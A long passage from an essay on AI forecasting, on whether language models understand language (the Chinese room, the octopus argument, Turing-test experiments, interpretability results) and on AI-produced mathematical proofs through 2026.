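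The RAND item has a similar problem. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test and calculated a verbal IQ of 155, but left out the parts that use pictures and blocks. If this result counts, the predicted machine arrived in 2023. The panel's usual pattern implied 90% confidence that it would arrive by about 2011, so any later date carried at least 3.3 bits of surprise. By this measure, the delay surprised the RAND panel about as much as the early olympiad gold medal surprised the specialists of 2022, for whom it carried 3.5 bits.

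### Biases in judging old predictions

People tend to quote predictions that were bold or badly wrong, so famous quotations are a poor guide to what informed people believed. Deliberate collections of forecasts can be unrepresentative too. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Collections also tend to miss people who thought the date was unknowable, because they seldom published a forecast.

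Some cautious forecasts have held up. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later directed American government funding for computing, reported an estimate that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking until 1980. That left about 15 years for people and computers to do such work together, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The 1960s would look much less naive if we judged them by Licklider's forecast instead of Simon's famous one.

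People's memories of their forecasts also change to fit events. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to things they believed had happened. Minsky's recollection of his own views may be an example from AI. He said in the 1990s that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take between four and 400 years. Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's endorsement of this range back only to 1981, and in 1967 Minsky had predicted it would take a single generation. He might have held both views, but a historian should give more weight to the statement from 1967.

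When a predicted event is vaguely defined, people can be generous in judging their own success. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of its judges in London that it was human, and the organizers announced that it had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which helped excuse its poor English and gaps in knowledge. Few researchers accepted the claim, though Turing had set a low enough bar that it was not absurd.

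Kurzweil's supporters often repeat that 86% of his predictions came true. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had volunteers grade predictions from his 1999 book. They judged his record surprisingly good but his own assessment of it very inaccurate, so even a successful forecaster's predictions need independent graders.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked whether people could have known in advance which predictions to trust. In 1955 the organizers of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, including McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, had proposed that ten people could, in two months, make significant progress towards machines that use language and form concepts. The organizers were among the best-qualified people in the world, while Dreyfus was a philosopher from outside the field. Armstrong and colleagues write that the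 Dartmouth forecast should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure available at the time, but that it was wildly inaccurate and Dreyfus was very prescient. Across their collection of dated AI forecasts, they found no sign that the dates were converging and no visible difference between experts' forecasts and other people's.

The case against experts is weaker than it was in 2014. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the actual outcomes of all four questions. Armstrong and colleagues also graded Dreyfus's predictions before language models showed he was too pessimistic about machines that learn.

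### Too early before 1975, too late after 2015

The dated forecasts in the table fit this pattern fairly well. All seven from before 1975 were too early. Of the ten since 2015 that give an error of at least a year, nine were too late, though five of those come from a single survey. But part of the later pattern is misleading, because as of 2026 a forecast for a distant date can have proved too late but not too early. If someone in 2016 predicted an event for 2050 and it came in 2025, we already know the forecast was too late. If the event won't come until 2080, nobody can yet know the forecast was too early, so the table marks it as open.

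Questions with deadlines that have passed avoid this problem. By June 2022, MATH and MMLU scores were well above the forecasts. Results on the 2025 questions about reading, knowledge, mathematics and the olympiad could have landed above or below the forecasts, and all four were better than the forecasters had thought likely. The dates forecast in 2016 for translation and essay writing have also passed or nearly passed. These cases support the later half of the pattern, but all of them depend on progress in language models, so they are closer to several measurements of one large surprise than to many separate surprises.

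The early forecasts also include exceptions, mostly from people who gave no dates. Wiener told Weaver in 1947 that mechanical translation held little promise, and Bar-Hillel ruled out high-quality automatic translation, but both were too pessimistic in the long run. ALPAC saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, which fairly described at least the next ten years. The 42% of computer scientists who expected in 1972 to wait more than fifty years were right.

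Since 2015, some forecasts have been too early and others accurate. In July 2020 Elon Musk said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, but in October 2026 there was still no agreed case of this. The researchers who were too pessimistic about essays and the Putnam in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but Grace and colleagues still listed this as a future achievement in 2023. Brooks was nearly right about conversation, and the AI Digest's forecasters were about right on benchmarks for 2025. Recent forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve at written work and mathematics, but they overestimated how quickly robots would improve at handling cloth, so they don't underestimate machines in general.

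## Whether today's systems understand language

People who hold the fourth view think that today's programs produce fluent text without understanding it, and that the machine people forecast therefore has not arrived and would still be a surprise. Some of their arguments apply to every computer program, however well it performs. Others apply only to programs that learn from text, and imply that such programs should make certain mistakes.

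### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that applies to every program. In steps, it goes:

1. A man who knows English but no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English.
2. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. To the man they are only shapes.
3. The rule book tells him which shapes to send back, and he follows it exactly.
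4. The rules are so good that the people outside think a Chinese speaker is answering.
5. The man still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
6. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the narrow conclusion of Searle's argument as the claim that a program may make a computer appear to understand language but can't make it really understand. The broader conclusion is that human minds are not programs and must come from biological processes. Searle did not object to simulating thought on a computer to study it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares this to simulating the weather, which is useful even though the simulation is not weather.

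The usual objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, the characters and the room, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. *The Systems Reply* recounts Searle's answer, which supposes that the man memorizes the rules and does all the work in his head. He is then the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

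This answer is weaker than it looks, because a lot happens in people's heads that they can't report. When the man says that he understands nothing, he may be right about the part of him that speaks English and wrong about the rest. It also helps to work out how long the job would take him. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about two calculations per parameter to choose one token. At one calculation a second, that is

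2 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 6,300 years.

I would not trust the feeling that nothing in the Chinese room understands Chinese. Most people picture someone leafing through a book for an afternoon, but the process would take six thousand years to produce one word. The systems reply blocks the inference from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing in the room does", but it doesn't prove that the room understands.

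Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes from the start that the answers are perfect, so the arrival of fluent machines is no evidence against him. He could have been 99% sure in 1980 that they would arrive by 2025 without contradicting his argument.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make an argument that does predict failures. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of things speakers want to get across, meaning is a relation

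M ⊆ E × I,

which is a set of pairs (e, i), each matching an expression with an intent it can convey. To understand is to recover i from e. For example, "It's cold in here" can be a request to shut the window. The listener starts from what the sentence conventionally means, then uses what she knows about the speaker and the room. A program that learns only by predicting text sees the expressions and never the intents, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text would let it work out how the two are connected.

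They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and pretends to be B.

The octopus manages small talk well, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it sends back the sort of praise that B used to give, and A may well accept this because she assumes a person wrote it. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail to help. They tried the question on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

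Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This counts somewhat against the prediction, but the octopus only overheard two people chatting, while developers train models on trillions of words that include survival guides. They also train current chatbots on images and reward them for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Bender and Koller were writing about systems trained only to predict text, so they can fairly say that today's chatbots are something else. But if they do, their argument is no longer much evidence about the systems people use.

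They also imagine a model that learns from all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without seeing what the programs do when they run. In 2023 Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tried something similar with programs that steer a robot around a grid. They found that the model's internal activity tracked the robot's position at each step, although the training text never included those steps. The text did describe the grid before and after each program ran, which gave the model some evidence of what the programs meant, so the experiment doesn't refute a strict version of the octopus argument. But ordinary text also contains such evidence, because people write down requests along with what happened next, and programmers publish tests that state the correct output for a given input.

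*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), which presents teaching materials on the counter-arguments, reports that many students find the debate captivating. This may be because the octopus story is easy to argue with.

### Chomsky and Marcus

In March 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but cannot explain. Saying that an apple will fall if you let go of it is a prediction. Adding that any such object would fall, because of gravity, is an explanation, which they considered the mark of real thinking. They also claimed that these programs can learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as they learn human ones.

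The essay suggested that a program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. The sentence actually means that it's no use talking to John, and language models normally interpret it correctly.

The evidence on impossible languages is more mixed. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on English and on distorted versions of it, including one that puts a verb's ending four words after the verb. The models learned real English more efficiently, which Chomsky's claim doesn't predict. In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues compared more languages and found that models often failed to separate possible languages from impossible ones. If Chomsky is right about this, language models are a poor theory of how children learn, but they might still understand language that they learned in a different way.

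Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, has a more practical objection. In a 2018 newspaper quotation that Bender and Koller reprint, he called the systems of the time "a really long way from truly understanding running prose". Two years later he and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story with you drinking it and dying. Marcus thinks such errors occur because the program doesn't keep a stable model of the situation and check its answers against it. In 2025 he gave the example of chess, where language models could recite the rules but still make illegal moves.

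New models usually get Marcus's old examples right, and he then finds new ones that they get wrong. Bar-Hillel criticized hand-written rules in the same way, expecting them to fail on the next example. This criticism is fair as long as the new examples are about as easy as the old ones, but if they keep getting harder, the models are improving in the way Marcus doubts.

### Why others think the models understand

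Researchers on the other side often start from Turing's point that we judge whether other people think by what they say and do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a program can't predict the next word of a good answer very well unless it understands the question. He had long thought that a machine would show understanding if it could explain why a joke was funny, and he was impressed when Google's PaLM model did this in 2022. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that names the murderer on its last page. Predicting that name well requires following the plot.

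This argument has the same gap as Mahoney's argument about perfect prediction. An imperfect program might do fairly well by guessing the least likely suspect every time.

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, argues that meaning comes in degrees. In a 2022 essay, he gives the example of the word "shehnai", an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held and played one has a rich grasp of the word, while someone who has only read that it resembles an oboe and that musicians play it at weddings understands it less well but still understands something. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued the same year that much of a word's meaning is in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Words like "unicorn" support their case, because people learn them without seeing a real example.

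In the 2022 survey of language researchers, conducted before ChatGPT came out, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Douglas Hofstadter is the best-known person to have changed his mind. In 2011 he told Davis that engineers would beat the Winograd Schema Challenge without solving understanding. In 2018 he criticized Google Translate in *The Atlantic*, using a passage about a couple who have "his car and her car". The program translated this as "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't distinguish his car from hers because French possessives agree with the car rather than its owner. In 2022 he called GPT-3 clueless because it gave a time when asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel.

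A year later Hofstadter said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought that machines might match human intelligence in principle, but that this was too far away to worry about. He had also believed that thinking needs loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, and was amazed at how much a network could do with signals that travel in only one direction. His reaction is a good example of surprise at a mechanism, but it is weaker as evidence that the models understand, since he was responding to the quality of their output and had no new argument about what understanding is. He also disliked GPT-4's attempt to write in his style.

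### Five-minute conversations

The experiments that met Turing's forecast are much better evidence about imitation than about understanding. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the program's human rival. The 1,023 games they analysed were short, with a median of eight messages.

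Some programs received only basic instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also given the personality of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, rarely writes more than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know much about the world. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, to check that the judges were paying attention.

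| Program | Instructions | Students chose it as the human | Prolific users chose it as the human | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Personality | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Personality | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

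GPT-4.5 doubled its score when prompted to act as a teenager with little to say. Jones and Bergen don't think it matters whether the model or the prompt gets the credit, because developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That is reasonable for judging whether machines can pass for people, but the prompt is a problem for judging whether they understand language, because the model is instructed to hide its knowledge. ELIZA also scored about as high as GPT-4o, though nobody believes it understands English as well.

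Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of their most reliable clues that a witness was human was that the witness didn't know something, since language models know about more things than people do. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a program seems, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

Other experiments give broadly similar results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a program. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a program. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people recognized real group discussions among machine-made ones 61% of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to recognize.

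*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a leading model passed the test in Finnish, partly because the judges did not believe a language model could have the knowledge of Finnish life that it showed. A machine can therefore pass because judges underestimate machines, and it might fail the same test a year later, once the judges have used one.

*RogueAI* (2026) observes that models routinely pass casual versions of the Turing test but few researchers treat this as evidence of intelligence. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) cites critics who objected decades ago that passing the test depends on human culture and style. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) adds that the classical test covers only a narrow slice of natural conversation. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, replies that common complaints, such as that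 the test rewards fooling people, mostly come from a later reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. Turing's own examples support Gonçalves to some extent. In one, the judge asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day when a spring day would do as well. Questions like that reveal much more about understanding than small talk does.

### Translation

Translation is a better test than small talk, because the text is fixed and a translator can't change the subject. Bar-Hillel wanted machines to translate as well as a qualified translator, without anyone checking their work. The Conference on Machine Translation compares systems every year. In 2025 its organizers evaluated 60 systems on texts chosen for difficulty, and professional annotators marked the errors for about half of the 30 language pairs. General-purpose language models did very well, and Google's Gemini 2.5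 Pro was among the best systems for most of the pairs that people judged.

Literature is harder for machines to translate. Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger compared published translations of novels with the output of models from 2024 and earlier. Professional translators preferred the human versions about 94% of the time, and the machine versions were more literal and less varied. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

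Languages with few speakers are a more interesting case because a model can't have learned much about them in training. Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues then found that almost all the benefit came from the translated sentences in the book and very little from the explanations of grammar. The model was matching examples rather than learning the language from a description of it, but people also learn a good deal of language from examples.

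For ordinary documents in widely spoken languages, machines are now close to Bar-Hillel's standard. He thought they could reach it only if they knew what readers know about the world, so by his reasoning they must have acquired much of that knowledge. He didn't consider whether they might have it in a form that falls short of understanding.

### Changing the question

Researchers can expose a model that relies on shortcuts by changing the questions slightly, just as a teacher can catch a student who has memorized the answers. Bender and Koller describe an early case in which this worked. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined Google's BERT model, which had done unexpectedly well on a test about arguments. They added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, and BERT's score fell to the level of guessing.

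Later models have lost much less accuracy. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by about 65% for the worst-affected model and by about 17% for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model.

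In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues took multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that reasons through the case should still succeed by rejecting the other options, while one that recognizes a familiar answer will look for it in vain. On the 68 questions that still made sense after the change, the models lost these shares of their accuracy:

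| Model | Trained to reason step by step | Loss in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 9 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 34 |
| GPT-4o | No | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 38 |

DeepSeek-R1's loss amounts to only six questions, so the models' exact order means little. But the two models trained to reason lost the least, which suggests that they relied less on recognizing answers. Some of the loss may also be unrelated to memory, because people find "none of the above" questions awkward too.

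Changing a problem can also make it harder. Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection so that the original solution method no longer worked. The score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points, and models sometimes applied the old method anyway. Memorization would produce these results, but some of the altered problems also needed more advanced mathematics.

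Developers have since replaced all these models, so none of the figures describes a leading system of late 2026. The figures do show that by 2025 models were doing more than memorizing, but did not yet reason as well when the wording changed. The 2025 olympiad results are especially good evidence because completely new questions rule out memorized answers more firmly than altered ones do. However, olympiad problems test mathematical reasoning far more than everyday language.

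### What models represent internally

Searle and Bender both treat what happens inside the machine as rules applied to shapes. Researchers can now look inside, and they find that even models trained on form alone sometimes develop an internal representation of what the form describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never gave the model a board, but its internal activity recorded which squares held which pieces. When they changed that record, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

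A model's internal picture of the world can be poor even when the model does a familiar task almost perfectly. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map its answers implied contained many streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

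Evidence from large models is more recent. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that Claude internally represented Texas before it answered "Austin".

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a more general method. At each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers h for every token. They measured how a small change to h at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

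J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

If we multiply a particular h by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual step for turning its final layer into words, we get a ranked list of words. These are the words that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to output at some point. They don't have to appear in the prompt or the answer.

For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but a pattern for "spider" appears in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the same amount of the "ant" pattern and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

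To check whether the pattern for "spider" just contains a bit of "eight", Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. The intermediate swap took effect earlier in the network. They also exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and a single swap changed all the answers appropriately. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Countries worked best and number words worst.

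Another experiment separates writing a language fluently from using the concept of that language. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. Asked which language the passage was in, it answered French. It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the old currency. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

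Both sides can cite this result. Sceptics have long said that fluent text doesn't prove understanding, and here a model writes good Spanish without relying on the representation it uses to reason about Spanish. But many different kinds of answer do depend on that representation, which a system that only matched surface patterns wouldn't need.

The researchers also removed the strongest of these patterns. The model could still classify the mood of a text, judge grammar and answer the multiple-choice questions in MMLU about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero in the most severe version. A high score on MMLU, which forecasters have used as a measure of progress, may therefore require very little of this kind of reasoning.

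The method has limits, and Anthropic was using it to study its own product. It can name only concepts that match a single token, and it produces a collection of words without showing how they relate. "Dog", "man" and "bites" could all be present without revealing who bit whom, and much of a sentence's meaning lies in such relations. Some of the word lists also make no sense to the researchers.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he says he is convinced that models store intermediate steps in a kind of working memory, but is less sure of some more detailed claims about its structure.

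Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this memory to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control, such as a plan for where to go shopping. The comparison comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but they warn against drawing close parallels with people. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its own past, and signals within each step travel only forwards. They note that it seems to lack the loops that Hofstadter thought a self required, although each word it writes becomes input for the next step. They also note that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with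 how it got the answer.

None of this shows that a model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. The evidence about meaning is better. Replacing one concept changes many connected answers, which supports Piantadosi and Hill's view that models learn how concepts relate to one another. This is much weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, because every connection the experiments found leads from words to other words, and none links the word "spider" to an actual spider.

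### What the disagreement is about

Two people who accept all of these results can still disagree over whether a model understands the word "spider". If they disagree only because they mean different things by "understand", no experiment will settle it. Someone blind from birth can know that red is closer to orange than to blue, that it is the colour of blood, and that drivers stop for it. Most of us would say that she understands "red" quite well but lacks something. The two people could resolve their disagreement by saying the same about the model and "spider".

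They might still disagree about whether the model has subjective experience. That is a question of fact, but there is no agreed way to answer it.

Other parts of the dispute are empirical. Bender and Koller's claim that form alone can't yield meaning rests on their definitions, so data can't refute it directly. But they also expected text-only systems to fail practical tests, and the claim would be much less interesting if a model trained only on text solved unfamiliar physical problems as well as people do. People who credit models with understanding should reconsider if the latest systems still stumble when someone rewords an easy question, or if swaps like "spider" for "ant" work only with facts that often appear together in text.

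Marcus has specified what would count against him. At the end of 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without making anything up. Another is to do much the same with a new novel.

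## Whether today's systems produce original thought

Some of the other tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet require new work as well as understanding, including a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Few people meet that standard. At the other extreme, a string of ten random words is probably new. Whether machines have original thoughts depends partly on how high one sets the standard, and machines have done much better in some fields than in others.

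### Degrees of originality

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, set out the most widely used distinctions in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea can be new to the person who has it, or new to the world. A child who notices that adding consecutive odd numbers from 1 always gives a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has had an idea that is new to her, though the ancient Greeks knew the rule. Boden took such ideas seriously because the same kind of thinking produces ideas that are new to the world. It is hard to tell whether a language model worked out such a rule or picked it up from its training text, so ideas that are new to the world are much more convincing evidence of original thought.

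Boden also described three ways of arriving at a new idea:

- combining familiar ideas, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system;
- exploring an established style, as a composer does by writing another fugue within the usual rules;
- changing the rules, as nineteenth-century mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries.

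She thought each way surprises people differently. A combination surprises us because it seemed improbable, while a change of rules surprises us because its result seemed impossible. Someone who takes Euclid's rules for granted assigns zero probability to a triangle whose angles don't add up to 180 degrees, so their surprisal is infinite when a geometer draws one on a sphere.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than a professional would normally play in that position. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. The stone proved very useful later, and AlphaGo won the game and the match.

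One part of AlphaGo, trained on human games, estimated how likely a person was to play each move. It gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits of surprise. AlphaGo played it anyway because other parts of the program, trained on games it had played against itself, rated the resulting position highly.

AlphaGo's move was new and good, and the program had not copied it from anyone. People who doubt its originality point out that AlphaGo could only search for moves that increased its chance of winning a game whose rules people had fixed. The move was therefore exploration in Boden's sense, which she counted as creative, but it did not change any rules. Doubters also say that AlphaGo had no idea it had done anything unusual, an objection to its originality in the inner sense.

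The 1 in 10,000 probability that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 is weak evidence of originality, since many terrible moves are just as unlikely. AlphaGo gave about the same probability to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win. The better evidence is that professionals later studied AlphaGo's games and began to play some of its ideas themselves, which they would be unlikely to do if the move had been a lucky accident.

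### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics offers clearer evidence than Go, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and specialists have already tried and failed to solve its open problems. Simon and Newell's Logic Theorist proved theorems in the 1950s, but people had already proved them.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, and about 650 were still open by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting for a benchmark. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It has a collection of mathematics papers but no internet access.

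OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, of which the successful ones account for less than $6,000. Astra made between two and five attempts at most of the remaining problems, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

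Bloom chose 68 problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them, so solving two is a better result than it sounds. Most professional mathematicians would presumably solve none in three days. The test may also underestimate the models, because a model gets no credit for a correct argument that it can't write in Lean within the budget.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI. It also notes that the training data of every model it had tested ended by June, before anyone had solved these problems, so those models could not have memorized a solution.

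### What was new in one solution

The best-known Erdős problem resolved in 2026 is how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

One can do better by shrinking the grid so that some longer step has length one. In a grid with spacing 1, each point has this many others at the distance shown:

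| Distance | Neighbours at that distance | Pairs, in a very large grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | about 2n |
| √5 | 8 | about 4n |
| √65 | 16 | about 8n |
| √1105 | 32 | about 16n |

The numbers under the roots are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17, and each extra prime of the right kind doubles the number of directions. The multiplier grows without limit, but extremely slowly, since every doubling needs a much bigger grid. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In symbols, the number of pairs should be at most

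n^(1 + C / log log n)

for some constant C, so the exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The construction keeps the idea behind the grid but replaces whole-number coordinates with more elaborate number systems, which contain many more steps of the same length. The exponent then stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however small, for arbitrarily large sets of points.

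Erdős had already used number theory to choose the best grid, and the theory of the larger number systems was decades old. The new idea was that those systems could beat the grid in a geometry problem where most specialists thought it was nearly optimal. This is a very good combination in Boden's sense. The proof takes 18 pages, but the Lean version that followed ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the written version could cite.

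### Fluids that blow up

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each one. According to The Week's *Proof*, the French mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that these problems were "totally inaccessible to computers".

One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the speed can become infinite, along with a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI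 found the proof, and calls it the most important by an AI model up to then, if it is correct.

The proof lets an outside force act on the fluid, as if someone were stirring it. Clay's official statement of the problem allows this, but whether a fluid can blow up on its own remains open. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes Clay as saying that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be unhurried. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

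A successful Lean check verifies only what is in the Lean file. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code did not match the proof in its paper, Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check still supports the theorem, but it does not verify the human-readable proof in the paper.

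On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, without the swarm of agents used for Navier–Stokes. The success rate was about 9% if each group settled one problem, but some groups contain only partial progress.

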